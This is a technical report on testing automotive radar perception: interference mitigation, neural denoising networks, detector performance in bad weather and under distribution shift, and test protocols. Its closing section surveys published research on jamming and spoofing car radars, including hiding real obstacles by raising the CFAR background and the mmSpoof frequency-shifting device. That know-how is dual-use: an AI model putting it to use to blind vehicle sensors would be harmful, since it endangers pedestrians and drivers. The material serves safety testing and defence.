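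In the simulations by Longman and colleagues, vehicles blocking the line of sight to the test car had a large effect. In medium traffic, 33 of 143 vehicles had a clear line to the test car, but in dense traffic only 23 of 334 did. Detection was worse in the medium traffic. In the worst cases, with most vehicles carrying radar and no countermeasures, the probability of detection fell below 20%. The simulated noise floor agreed with outdoor measurements to within 1.5 dB, which supports the signal model but not the simulation's assumptions about traffic.

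It is much less certain how often drivers meet such conditions. Longman and colleagues consider present levels of interference manageable because relatively few vehicles carry radar, but they expect this to change. The *COSMOS dataset for co-existence/ interference analysis and simultaneous scene representation* contains radar recordings made under interference in cruise-control and cross-traffic trials. Planned trials like these show the effects of interference but can't measure how common it is in ordinary traffic, and published rates are hard to find. A developer with access to raw samples can measure the rate by counting the chirps that contain interference bursts and recording the location and traffic density.

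Roadside radars can add to the interference. A report by the ECC, the committee of European spectrum regulators, proposes that fixed scanning radars leave car radars undisturbed for at least 240 ms in every 250 ms. At 20 frames per second, the remaining 10 ms would overlap one or two of every five frames, so a rule that confirms an obstacle when it is detected in three of five frames could still work.

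### Changing the transmission

The most direct way to prevent interference is to keep chirps from different radars from overlapping. Buller and colleagues used the literature and interviews with manufacturers to estimate what several methods could achieve.

| Method | Estimated reduction in interference | Needs agreement across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frequency bands for front- and rear-facing radars | 60–80 dB | yes |
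| Polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates) set by the radar's position on the car | 10–15 dB | yes |
| Beamforming, which combines the antennas to favour one direction | 5–10 dB | no |
| Detecting and repairing affected samples | 3–20 dB | no |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Prior-Guided Deep Interference Mitigation for FMCW Radars* that when beamforming suppresses the direction of an interferer, it also suppresses echoes from that direction. If the interference comes from an oncoming car's radar, beamforming can therefore suppress the echo from a pedestrian crossing in front of that car.

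A radar can also change frequency by itself. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar*, simulated a congested motorway with 150 vehicles per kilometre. In one strategy, the radar measures interference during the pause between frames and moves to a random new frequency if it finds any. In the other, it moves only after interference has corrupted at least 20% of the chirps in a frame. For front radars, waiting for corrupted chirps worked best when little bandwidth was available, but measuring during the pause worked better than waiting as bandwidth grew. Both strategies did better than keeping one frequency, which is probably what current products do. Changing frequency at every chirp worked best with very wide bandwidth but is hard to build.

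The simulation used radars at 140 GHz, a band still under study for cars, and gave every interferer identical chirp settings. It builds on *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026), which checked its approach against simulated receivers with CFAR. The score is the average time between failures, where a failure means three lost frames in a row. A tester should convert that score before using it. A system that needs detections in three of five frames fails when any three of the five are lost, so it would fail more often than a system that fails only after three losses in a row. But three front-radar frames last only 77 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 2.3 m, so the length of each gap in detection matters more than the number of gaps.

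The most effective method that Longman and colleagues simulated gave each radar its own slots in time and frequency, synchronised by satellite, for example. This method is also among the hardest to introduce, since competing manufacturers would have to agree on it. Random pauses between chirps helped very little, because the simulated radars already had varied settings.

### Cutting out the burst

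If interference still arrives, the radar can try to repair the signal. The simplest repair, called zeroing, finds samples with unusually high amplitude and sets them to zero. The radar can then fill the gaps with an estimate of the missing echo.

Zeroing one burst of 2.7 microseconds removes only 7% of the chirp's samples. But if 15 such radars each crossed the chirp once at random times, the bursts would cover nearly two thirds of it. Zeroing them would then lose about 4.5 dB of signal-to-noise ratio, even if it removed all the interference. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (2025) reports that repair methods in general also perform worse as the number of interferers grows, including recent neural networks that reconstruct the clean signal. With many interferers, the bursts overlap the echoes too thoroughly for any method to separate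 them reliably.

The length of the gaps varies from chirp to chirp, so the strength of each echo seems to fluctuate, and the second Fourier transform turns this fluctuation into false peaks at other speeds. Those peaks can cause false alarms or raise the CFAR threshold near a weak target.

### The fractional Fourier method

*FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (Oswald and Pernkopf, 2025) describes a way to remove the interference burst with less damage to the echoes. On a plot of frequency against time, an echo is a horizontal line and a burst is a slanted one. An ordinary Fourier transform in effect rotates this plot by 90 degrees, which compresses each horizontal line into a peak. A fractional Fourier transform can rotate it by any angle, including the one that compresses the burst's slanted line into a peak.

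The method computes the transform at 113 angles between −80 and 80 degrees and finds the highest peak. If that peak is at least 20 dB above its surroundings, the method treats it as interference and sets it and a few neighbouring cells to zero. It repeats the search until no peak meets this threshold, then completes the rotation to 90 degrees, where the remaining echoes appear at their usual distances. Removing each burst also removes some echo energy, but much less than ordinary zeroing does.

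The 80-degree limit keeps the method from mistaking strong echoes for interference near 90 degrees. But it also lets through interference whose slope is close to the radar's own, which is the kind that produces false objects. The method can also miss bursts cut short by the end of a chirp.

Oswald and Pernkopf chose a fixed procedure over a neural network because nobody has yet proved that networks are robust enough for this safety-critical job. On 250 simulated recordings with one to three interferers, the procedure beat ordinary zeroing and a median filter on every measure, including the share of object cells found and the false-alarm rate. The simulation left out reflections from the surroundings and receiver saturation caused by strong interference.

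### Networks that clean the signal

In an early study, *Complex Signal Denoising and Interference Mitigation for Automotive Radar*, Rock, Toth and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network to remove interference from range-speed maps. All their data were simulated. They measured performance by the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which compares the average power at the objects' peaks with the average power of the background.

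| Signal | SINR |
|---|---|
| With interference | 26.67 dB |
| After zeroing, with perfect detection of the bursts | 40.42 dB |
| With ordinary noise but no interference | 46.16 dB |
| After the network | 98.84 dB |

The network's output scores more than 50 dB better than a signal that never had interference, which removing interference alone cannot achieve. Rock and colleagues conclude that the network implicitly detects objects and suppresses everything else. Under severe interference, it failed to recognise some real objects and suppressed them too. The network is therefore a detector with a hidden threshold, and it runs before the detector whose threshold engineers can adjust.

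It is unclear how any of the later networks treats weak echoes. Ristea, Anghel and Ionescu (2020), in *Fully Convolutional Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, reported an average gain of 13.06 dB in signal-to-noise ratio, compared with 5.44 dB for zeroing. They calculated the gain only for the strongest target in each signal, so it doesn't measure how the network treats the weaker echo from a pedestrian beside a car.

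Wang and colleagues train their network with a penalty that favours outputs with few distinct beat frequencies. The penalty helps the network reject slanted bursts and learn from an eighth of the data, but it could also make the network delete faint echoes. Radar-STDA, by Liu and colleagues, combines the current range-speed map with the two before it and reaches an SINR of up to 17.08 dB. The earlier frames help with an obstacle that has been in view for a while, but they contain no echo from a child who has just stepped out from behind a parked car. A tester should therefore check how the network treats the first frame of a new object.

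In *RIMformer*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a transformer network to reconstruct the raw samples of each chirp. They report that it restored targets in both simulations and measurements. Their simulated training signals each contain one to three targets, all within 45 m. A car at 80 km/h needs 52 m to stop, so it must detect obstacles farther away than any target in the training data.

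| Network | Interference in the training data | Use of real radar signals |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and colleagues, 2019 | one to three simulated radars | none |
| Ristea and colleagues, 2020 | one simulated radar | tried on real-world samples, with one example shown |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | simulated | tested on measured signals without retraining |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | simulated, added to real recordings | real echoes and clutter in the data |
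| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | up to five simulated radars | tested on measured signals |

Results on measured signals suggest that what a network learns in simulation can carry over to real hardware, but generalizing to denser traffic is harder. When Rock and colleagues trained on at most two interferers and tested on three, the one extra radar reduced their best network's SINR by 23.89 dB, though the network still beat the conventional methods. A much smaller network with 160 parameters lost only 5.6 dB. The General Motors tests used up to 30 interferers, six times the maximum in any training set whose size the table gives.

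### Why a cleaner signal is not fewer missed obstacles

In the CFAR example, the car had a peak power of 380 units and the pedestrian 12, for an average of 196. Suppose a network deletes the pedestrian and lowers the background by 20 dB. The average over the two object positions falls to 190, a loss of only 0.1 dB, so the SINR improves by 19.9 dB, nearly a hundredfold, even though the pedestrian is gone.

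Even without such a deletion, a gain in decibels overstates the benefit once most targets are easy to find. Ristea and colleagues also measured how well the cleaned signals separate targets from noise, using the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Zeroing scored 0.951, their network 0.972, and a signal without interference 0.978. The network's gain in decibels was more than twice that of zeroing, but its score was only 0.021 higher. Neither the decibel gain nor this score measures the rate of encounter misses.

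### A test protocol

The main target should be a pedestrian dummy with a radar cross-section of about −5 dBsm, tested first alone and then next to a parked car. A metal reflector of known cross-section should stand elsewhere in view as a control. Dummies vary from day to day, so testers should alternate runs with the interferers on and off within one session.

Runs with 0, 1, 5, 15 and 30 interferers would allow comparison with the General Motors results. Some interferers should have varied chirps, and others should be the same model of radar as the one under test, since two cars of the same model can meet on any road. The interferers should be placed in oncoming traffic, on a car ahead with a rear-facing radar, and on a car alongside whose signal reflects off the target. In the hardest arrangement, the pedestrian stands directly between the test car and an oncoming one.

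Low-power radars placed nearby can replace distant ones, because an interferer with 1/121 of the power at 5 m has the same effect as the original at 55 m. However, a fixed array reproduces only one moment, while interference from a real oncoming car grows as it approaches, so some runs need moving vehicles. Engineers can create many more cases by adding recorded interference to raw samples from approaches without interference. This works as long as the receiver would not have saturated, which engineers can check using the track runs.

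Each recording should then go through the same detector twice, once with signal repair and once without. In this invented result, each distance band has the same number of frames with a pedestrian.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Recall without interference | With 15 interferers | With 15 interferers and a cleaning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 20–40 m | 98% | 84% | 97% |
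| 40–60 m | 95% | 60% | 52% |
| All | 97% | 81% | 83% |

The network improves overall recall but worsens detection beyond 40 m, where a car at 80 km/h has to begin braking. Testers should also report encounter misses for the same runs, because interference from a car that stays in view can last for a whole approach.

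## Testing in bad weather and unfamiliar surroundings

Bad weather, like interference, can last for a vehicle's whole approach to an obstacle. Radar's reputation for coping with it rests on two claims that people often confuse, one about radio waves and one about trained detectors. Radio waves pass through fog better than light does, but they don't have this advantage in rain. Whether a trained radar detector works equally well in any weather depends on the network and its training data, and some networks lose most of their accuracy in snow.

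### How much power the weather takes

Rain, fog and snow weaken the radar wave in both directions. If they take γ decibels per kilometre, an object R metres away loses 2γR/1000 dB of its echo. The example radar detects a pedestrian at 75 m in clear air, so in bad weather it detects the same pedestrian out to the distance R that satisfies

40 log₁₀(75/R) = 2γR/1000

*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the loss in rain and fog. The table applies them to a 77 GHz radar and a 905 nm lidar. The snow figure comes from the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021).

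| Weather | Radar loss | Lidar loss | Radar detects the pedestrian within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 50 m visibility | 1.8 dB/km | about 330 dB/km | 74 m |
| Snow, 10 mm/h | about 6 dB/km | – | 71 m |
| Rain, 16 mm/h | 8 dB/km | 7 dB/km | 70 m |
| Rain, 25 mm/h | 11 dB/km | 9 dB/km | 69 m |
| Rain, 98 mm/h | 30 dB/km | 23 dB/km | 61 m |

Fog droplets are far smaller than the radar's wavelength and barely affect it. Weihmayr and colleagues fitted the lidar's loss in fog to their measurements and got about a fifth of the formula's value, which is still nearly 40 times the radar's loss. Raindrops are millimetres across, close to the 3.9 mm wavelength, and in rain radar loses slightly more than lidar. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a review, reports the same ordering. The 2021 survey gives lidar a much larger loss in heavy rain, 35 dB/km, but this figure assumes visibility below 500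 m. The fog formula gives 34 dB/km at that visibility, so the survey's figure probably describes fog better than rain.

Measurements support the radar figures for ordinary rain. *Rain Attenuation at Millimeter Wave and Low-THz Frequencies* (2019) compared several models with losses measured at 77 GHz in rain of up to about 20 mm/h, and the standard formula of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) fitted best. Losses in extreme rain are less predictable. Lewark, Mahler and Antes sent a 77 GHz signal down a 90 m climate wind tunnel and back, and found losses that differed from the ITU formula by several tens of dB/km, because the formula doesn't account for drop size. An extra 30 dB/km in the heaviest rain would cut the pedestrian's detection distance from 61 m to 52 m.

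In most rain, the wet road matters more than the lost radar signal. If the car can still brake at 6 m/s², rain of 25 mm/h lowers its maximum speed for stopping in time for the pedestrian from 98 to 93 km/h. If the wet road allows only 3 m/s², that maximum falls to 68 km/h.

Rain can reflect radar signals as well as absorb them. Weihmayr and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 m in an indoor hall with artificial rain and fog. In rain of 98 mm/h, the radar reported more points than expected at distances up to 15 m, although it kept only points that recurred from frame to frame. A test that counts points near the dummy could therefore include reflections from rain and overstate how well the radar detects pedestrians. Their model for predicting detection range also uses a pedestrian cross-section of about 10 m², the value for a car, and corrects the result with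 a factor fitted to one radar, so its predictions may not hold for another.

The effects are harder to separate outdoors. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, observed fixed targets up to 250 m away for two years, with weather instruments spread across the site. In several cases, sensor performance varied with rain rate and visibility. But wet sensor windows and wet targets also changed the readings, and the researchers found it difficult to define the weather severity at which a sensor becomes unreliable. A car that slows down at a fixed rain rate may therefore do so too late. The measured current range of its sensors would be a better guide.

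### K-Radar and what its scores mean

Testing a trained detector in bad weather requires labelled recordings, and K-Radar remains the most widely used set, according to Peng and colleagues. It has about 35,000 frames from 58 recordings made in South Korea with one radar. The labels mark road users with 3D boxes and classify the weather as normal, overcast, fog, rain, sleet, light snow or heavy snow. Nobody measured the weather during the recordings, so "rain" may mean drizzle or a downpour.

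K-Radar results are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. The most common version compares boxes as seen from above and accepts a predicted box if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least 30% of the area the two cover together. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a box of the right size passes even if it is 2.4 m too far forward or almost 1 m to one side. A stricter version compares box volumes, so height matters too.

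The usual scoring area ends 72 m ahead of the car, which is the stopping distance from 96 km/h on a dry road. The scores therefore don't measure detection at the longer distances needed at motorway speeds.

### Training in clear weather and testing in snow

Distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the conditions in which it is used. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) measures how much this shift lowers a radar detector's performance. The team trained two networks, RTNH and SECOND, once on normal weather alone and once on all seven K-Radar conditions. Both training sets had 8,764 frames, so sample size could not explain a difference in scores. The table gives the scores for cars, viewed from above.

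| Test weather | RTNH, normal-weather training | RTNH, mixed training | Difference | Difference for SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 18.3 | 83.0 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Heavy snow | 11.0 | 40.1 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Sleet | 55.1 | 75.3 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| Rain | 35.5 | 48.1 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Fog | 72.0 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Overcast | 37.1 | 34.7 | −2.3 | 0.9 |
| Normal | 35.4 | 32.8 | −2.7 | −0.4 |

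Snow lowered scores the most. The networks trained in normal weather lost about 65 points in light snow, and in heavy snow their volume-based scores for cars fell to 0 and 0.8. They scored zero for buses and trucks in both heavy snow and sleet.

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because they come from tests in the same weather. RTNH trained in normal weather scored 72 in fog and 35 in normal weather, probably because the fog recordings contain easier scenes. Measuring how much performance it lost in fog therefore requires the score of a network trained for fog.

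The average echo power in the snow recordings was also much lower than in normal weather, perhaps because ice or snow covered the sensor. A blocked radar may therefore explain part of the snow result. The test set is also small, with 14 recordings for seven kinds of weather, so a single drive can largely determine the result for one kind. Zhang and colleagues repeated each training run three times, which measures how much the score varies with training but not how much it would change with different drives.

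### Rain in Germany and a change of road

The same team got a different result with Bosch's own recordings, about 245,000 frames from five forward-facing 4D radars in eight German cities. In rain, networks trained in normal weather performed at least as well as those trained in rain. In normal weather, however, RTNH trained in rain scored 7.4 points lower by volume than RTNH trained in normal weather. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 60,000 frames did not close the gap, and training on a mix of weather brought no advantage.

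One likely reason for the disagreement is that the datasets convert the radar tensor into points differently. K-Radar's method keeps a fixed percentage of the strongest cells, while Bosch uses CFAR-type peak detection. With a fixed percentage, rain clutter can displace cells from an obstacle that reflects radar weakly. A supplier cannot settle the question by citing either dataset, because changing the processing before the network can change how weather affects the network.

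The Bosch recordings also allowed a test of road types, with 200,000 labelled objects in each training set. These are RTNH's volume-based scores for cars:

| Training roads | Tested in towns | Tested on rural roads | Tested on motorways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 38.6 | 47.8 | 45.8 |
| Rural roads | 37.1 | 53.6 | 48.1 |
| Motorways | 30.3 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| All three | 35.3 | 50.8 | 47.8 |

Training on motorways lowered the score in towns by 8.3 points, the largest drop in the table. Town recordings average 8.1 cars per frame, compared with 4.1 on motorways, and contain more buildings and roadside objects. A system developed for motorways therefore needs new tests before it is allowed to stay active after the car leaves the motorway.

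### Newer detectors, weather by weather

Newer networks have raised the K-Radar scores, but not equally in all weather. *STAR* (Song, Paek and Kong, 2026) replaces CFAR with a network that learns which cells help a detector and keeps the best 8,192. The paper compares this method with three earlier radar-only detectors, using the bird's-eye-view scores for cars.

| Weather | RTNH | RTNH+ | RADE-Net | STAR |
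|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.4 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| Normal | 58.5 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 73.4 |
| Overcast | 64.2 | 77.4 | 74.6 | 79.9 |
| Fog | 76.2 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 89.7 |
| Rain | 58.4 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| Sleet | 60.3 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |
| Light snow | 57.6 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 87.5 |
| Heavy snow | 56.6 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 67.0 |

STAR has the best overall score, but RADE-Net beats it in fog, rain, sleet and heavy snow. STAR's lead also depends on the number of cells it keeps. Keeping half or twice as many lowers its overall score to about 68, slightly below RADE-Net's.

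These scores are probably too high for both old and new networks. K-Radar's official split, which Leitgeb and colleagues used for RADE-Net, puts frames from the same recordings in the training and test sets. When Zhang and colleagues split the data by recording instead, RTNH scored 33 to 35 in normal weather, compared with 58.5 above. They also used a wider scoring area and less training data, so the split accounts for only part of the difference.

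Results for cars also say little about pedestrians. Leitgeb and colleagues trained a version of RADE-Net on four kinds of road user, with these scores from above:

| Road user | All weather | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 63.21 | 61.29 | 89.13 | 58.69 | 44.45 | 72.22 | 63.33 |
| Bus or truck | 48.29 | 40.77 | – | 1.05 | 17.99 | 72.56 | 85.94 |
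| Pedestrian | 6.79 | 0.99 | 19.94 | 0.99 | 1.60 | – | – |
| Bicycle | 1.49 | 1.49 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mean of the scored classes | 29.95 | 26.13 | 54.53 | 20.24 | 21.53 | 72.39 | 74.63 |

The network detects almost no pedestrians or cyclists. Its score of 0.99 for pedestrians appears to be 1/101 as a percentage. An evaluator that averages precision at 101 levels of recall gives this score when a network reaches only the lowest level, which means it detected fewer than 1% of the pedestrians. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the poor results to the weak echoes of pedestrians and cyclists, masking by larger objects, and too few examples in the dataset.

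The means in the bottom row are misleading. The mean for heavy snow is nearly three times the mean for normal weather because it leaves out pedestrians and bicycles, which have no score in heavy snow. The gap between the trucks' scores, 1.05 in rain and 85.94 in heavy snow, is also too large for weather to plausibly explain. Both scores probably depend on a few recordings.

Small samples leave wide uncertainty even when every approach is independent. If a detector confirms the pedestrian in 18 of 20 approaches, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Counting the hundreds of frames in those approaches as separate trials would make the interval misleadingly narrow, because the frames from each approach show the same pedestrian.

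### New radars, vehicles and countries

Switching to a different radar model changes the network's input even on the same road. A car 4.5 m long spans 30 range cells on a radar with 15 cm cells but only 6 on one with 75 cm cells, so a network that has learned the shape of cars with one radar may not recognise them with the other. Peng and colleagues describe Dual Radar, a dataset recorded with two different 4D radars in the same scenes, which lets testers separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of the place.

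Mounting height also affects where echoes fade. In the earlier multipath example, the radar was 0.5 m above the road and the echo faded at 128 m and 64 m. With the radar at 0.8 m on a van, it would fade at 205 m and 103 m. The fading pattern on the van would therefore differ from the one a network had learned on the car.

Little published evidence shows how well radar detectors work in a country where they were not trained. Zhang and colleagues cite lidar research that found a distribution shift between German training data and American roads. They did not train on their own Korean radar data and test on their German data. That test would not have isolated the effect of the country, because the radar and the processing also differed between the two datasets.

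Further training on recordings from a new site can improve detection there. *Robust 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar Perception in Adversarial Environments*, a University of Waterloo thesis, took a network trained on public data and trained it further on recordings from dusty indoor spaces with many metal surfaces, which substantially improved pedestrian detection. The thesis also tested a pipeline of fixed rules, which could not detect pedestrians who stood completely still. Testers should repeat the original road tests after such retraining, since the network may have become worse at them.

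### Objects that training data rarely contain

A fallen ladder, a deer or a motorcyclist lying in the road may be missing from the training data, and none of them is among RADE-Net's four classes. The network might still detect a deer by mistaking it for a pedestrian, which is good enough if the car brakes. But if it gives the deer low scores in every class, the car will receive no warning.

A fallen rider combines several difficulties described earlier: the body lies low and still, and the motorbike beside it may mask its echo.

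Learned preprocessing may also discard echoes from unfamiliar obstacles. STAR learns to keep the radar cells that help detectors find cars, buses and trucks, and its training does not reward keeping the echo from a tyre carcass.

Testers can estimate how often the network will miss unfamiliar objects by leaving one class, such as bicycles, out of its training data and counting how often it still reports a bicycle as an obstacle of any kind. They should also place real debris and dummies in unusual positions on a test track and process the same raw recordings with both the network and CFAR. If CFAR detects an object that the network misses, the echo was strong enough to detect and the problem is in the network.

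### Euro NCAP's 2026 variations

Euro NCAP now adds "robustness layers" to its standard track tests, which vary the target, the surroundings or the driver's behaviour. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues used car targets to test the layers that a track can reproduce. They fitted a saloon with a production long-range radar in the grille and a production camera behind the windscreen. A satellite positioning system accurate to 2 cm recorded the target's true position.

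| Variation | Effect on the radar | Effect on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | no significant effect | far fewer detections, larger distance and speed errors |
| Target at an angle | sideways position error for a stationary car | fewer detections at 100–150 m, larger distance errors closer in |
| Different target speed | small distance errors in turning and head-on tests | no significant effect |
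| Signs and other clutter | small distance errors for a stationary car | no significant effect |
| Rain, fog, dirt or ice | not tested | not tested |
| Unusual target appearance | not tested | not tested |

Perez and colleagues found that the radar's detection rate barely changed, but they did not test bad weather or unusual targets, the variations most likely to reduce it. They expect both weather and a target's appearance to have a significant effect. For bad weather, Euro NCAP mostly accepts data from public roads as evidence. The study left out unusual targets because sensors are trained on real cars and people, and may not recognise an altered dummy as either. In the tests with a crossing car, neither sensor detected the target early enough for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

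The study's matching rule may also count some misses as detections. A detection is discarded only if its position error exceeds both 5 m and 15% of the target's distance. For a car 100 m away, a detection 14 m off still counts, so a nearby sign could be mistaken for the car in the clutter tests. A repeat of the study should use a tighter limit and add pedestrians.

### Dividing the data and reporting the results

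Testing begins with a written list of the conditions in which the system may operate, covering road types, speeds, light, rain, snow and visibility. Smith and colleagues point to the standard ISO 34503 and the British guide PAS 1883:2025 for describing these conditions. A rain limit must state the period over which rainfall is averaged. If rain falls at 100 mm/h for six minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is only 10 mm/h, so a car could drive through a cloudburst while the rain stayed within an hourly limit of 10 mm/h. Smith and colleagues say that descriptions of snow and other solid precipitation still need work.

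Testers should then divide the recordings into training and test sets before anyone trains a network. At 60 km/h and 20 frames per second, a car moves only 0.83 m between frames, so assigning individual frames at random gives nearly every test frame an almost identical neighbour in the training set. Keeping each recording within one set removes those neighbours, but two recordings of the same road still contain the same guardrails and signs.

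| Test data | What they share with the training data | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | road, day, radar and often the same obstacle | very little |
| New drives on the same roads | road and radar | use on those roads on other days |
| New towns and roads | radar and mounting | use on similar roads elsewhere |
| New radar or vehicle | as much as possible apart from the hardware | a change of hardware |
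| A kind of weather absent from training | radar, and roads where possible | some ability to cope with the unexpected |

Weather left out of training must also be left out of the data that engineers use to choose thresholds. Once they adjust the network in response to its results in sleet, for instance, sleet is no longer an unseen condition, and the next version must be tested in a different one.

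For each condition, the report should give recall by distance band and the number of encounter misses, along with how many separate approaches and places each figure is based on. It should also record the measured rain rate or visibility, the road surface and the state of the sensor cover. Any condition with too few approaches should stay in the table, marked as having insufficient evidence.

### What simulation, track and road tests can prove

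Simulation can run thousands of approaches to an obstacle and change one factor at a time, but its results depend on the radar model. According to *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), simulated radar is in practice lidar geometry with noise added, and it leaves out multipath and the effects of rain and snow. Peng and colleagues describe one dataset, VoD-Fog, that adds artificial fog to lidar recordings and leaves the radar points unchanged. It can be used to test how well a system combining lidar and radar performs when fog degrades the lidar data, but not whether fog affects radar, because the dataset assumes that it does not.

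| Method | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | that the software fails in a given case, if the simulated signal is realistic | the miss rate on real roads |
| Weather hall or test track | how a known target, distance and rain rate affect detection | performance among real traffic and natural weather |
| Public roads | how the system performs in the places and weather it met | the cause of each miss, or performance in conditions it did not meet |

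Weather halls introduce their own distortions. Smith and colleagues note that artificial drops often differ from natural ones, the paths through the rain are short, and the walls can affect radar in particular. Weihmayr and colleagues used a rain area 50 m long, which is shorter than the 52 m a car needs to stop from 80 km/h.

Road data avoid these problems but accumulate slowly. The British site recorded 206 hours of visibility below 1,000 m between January 2022 and March 2024, about 1% of the time, so a test fleet there would drive about 100 hours for each hour in mist or fog. Even then, it might not encounter a pedestrian stepping into the road in those conditions. Developers can use the rare road recordings to check whether the track and the simulation produce similar signals, then stage the dangerous approaches on the track.

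## Testing against hostile radio transmissions

An attacker can time a transmission for the moment when a missed obstacle would do the most harm, whereas bad weather and accidental interference do not depend on whether a pedestrian is in the road. Miss rates measured in ordinary traffic therefore do not predict how a radar performs under attack. Testers have to stage the attack, after deciding what kind of attacker to assume.

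### The threat model

A threat model is a written description of the attacker's position, equipment, knowledge and goal. *Who is in Control?* (2020), a study of attacks on car radar, gives a complete example. Its attackers stand beside the road with a receiver and a transmitter. They know the radar's type and chirp settings, but they cannot touch the car or alter its software. They do not need to know how the car interprets the radar data. Their goal is to cause the car to make a dangerous driving decision.

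Keeping the radar's settings secret gives little protection if the attacker can buy the same radar and study it, as *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Xu and Liu) assumes. The threat model should also list the defences the attacker knows about, since some defences work only against an attacker who does not expect them. For a motorway system, it might describe an attacker in a vehicle 75 m ahead who knows every defence, does not know the chirp settings at first, and wants to hide a stopped car for the whole approach.

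### Why removing an object is the hardest attack

Jamming floods the radar with unwanted signals so that it detects little or nothing. Spoofing makes the radar measure something false. A spoofer can add a false object (a ghost), make a real object appear to be somewhere else, or remove a real object from the radar's output. Ghosts mainly cause false braking, while removal causes missed obstacles, the failure that matters most here.

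To add a ghost, the attacker needs a signal that resembles an echo and exceeds the detection threshold. Removing a real object is harder because its echo still reaches the radar. Ordean and Garcia (2022) point out in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* that the attacker also cannot observe that echo as the radar receives it. The usual approach is to raise the background level around the object until CFAR discards its echo, just as the parked car's echo hid the pedestrian in the earlier example.

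The attack also has to succeed in nearly every frame. Suppose it has a 70% chance of hiding an obstacle in each frame, independent of the other frames, and the software uses the three-of-five rule. Over eight groups of five frames, or two seconds, the software has a 76% chance of confirming the obstacle. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the obstacle in each frame, the software's chance drops to 7%.

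In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that a removal attack leads to a collision only if it works reliably from frame to frame and the car relies on radar alone. They add that removal needs strong signals, which limits how far the attacker can be from the car.

### From cables to open air

Yan and colleagues tested jamming on a production car in 2016. They parked a Tesla Model S 2–3 m from a cart of equipment, which the dashboard displayed as a vehicle ahead. The vehicle disappeared from the display when they switched on a jammer on the cart and came back when they switched it off. This happened in every repetition, whether the Autopilot driver-assistance system was on or off.

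The result is striking because it involved a complete production system, but the range was very short and nothing was moving. The display does not show whether emergency braking would still have worked, and Yan and colleagues do not say whether the car warned its driver. Their spoofing attempt was less successful. They made the displayed distance change periodically but could not time the signals precisely.

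Several early spoofing experiments avoided the timing problem by connecting the attacker to the radar. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) produced ghost objects whose distance and speed changed together, as a real vehicle's would. However, 15 m cables linked the attacker to the radar, according to Ordean and Garcia, so the experiment did not show that the attack works over the air.

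Ordean and Garcia then wirelessly attacked a 77 GHz radar model that manufacturers use as a reference when testing driver-assistance systems. The attacking radar was an identical unit 4 m away, with the same chirp settings but no link to its target. It created ghost objects that moved at 0.016 m/s, far slower than traffic.

Added noise also hid real objects from a CFAR detector that averages neighbouring cells. A detector that uses a ranked value instead of an average, similar to the median in the earlier example, still found a metal corner reflector. Ordean and Garcia could hide the remaining objects only by adding ghosts with stronger signals. They report that the attack behaved consistently on their devices but give no success rate. The experiment also does not show how much noise would hide an object from a production radar, because they set the averaging detector to a false-alarm probability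 of 39% per cell, which is far too high for a car.

### mmSpoof

Vennam, Jain and colleagues built a device that receives a radar's signal, shifts its frequency slightly and sends it back (*mmSpoof*, 2023). The shift changes both the distance and the speed that the radar measures. The device works out the radar's settings from the signal it receives and does not have to predict when the next chirp will start.

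The team tested the device on a commercial 24 GHz radar at distances of 30–100 m, first with both the device and the radar stationary, then with the radar on a moving car. In the moving test, they aimed to add 30 m to the distance and 2 m/s to the speed. They report median "success rates" of 98.23% for distance and 97.34% for speed, but these figures measure accuracy, not how often the attack worked. A rate of 98.23% means the distance was off by about 1.8%, or 0.54 m in 30 m.

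Vennam and colleagues did not test whether their device could remove a real object from the radar's detections, and the device cannot change an object's apparent direction. A vehicle carrying it would still return its own echo, so a radar that reports both this echo and the device's could detect the vehicle at its true distance. The tests also did not include a braking system or a radar in the 76–81 GHz band.

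### MadRadar

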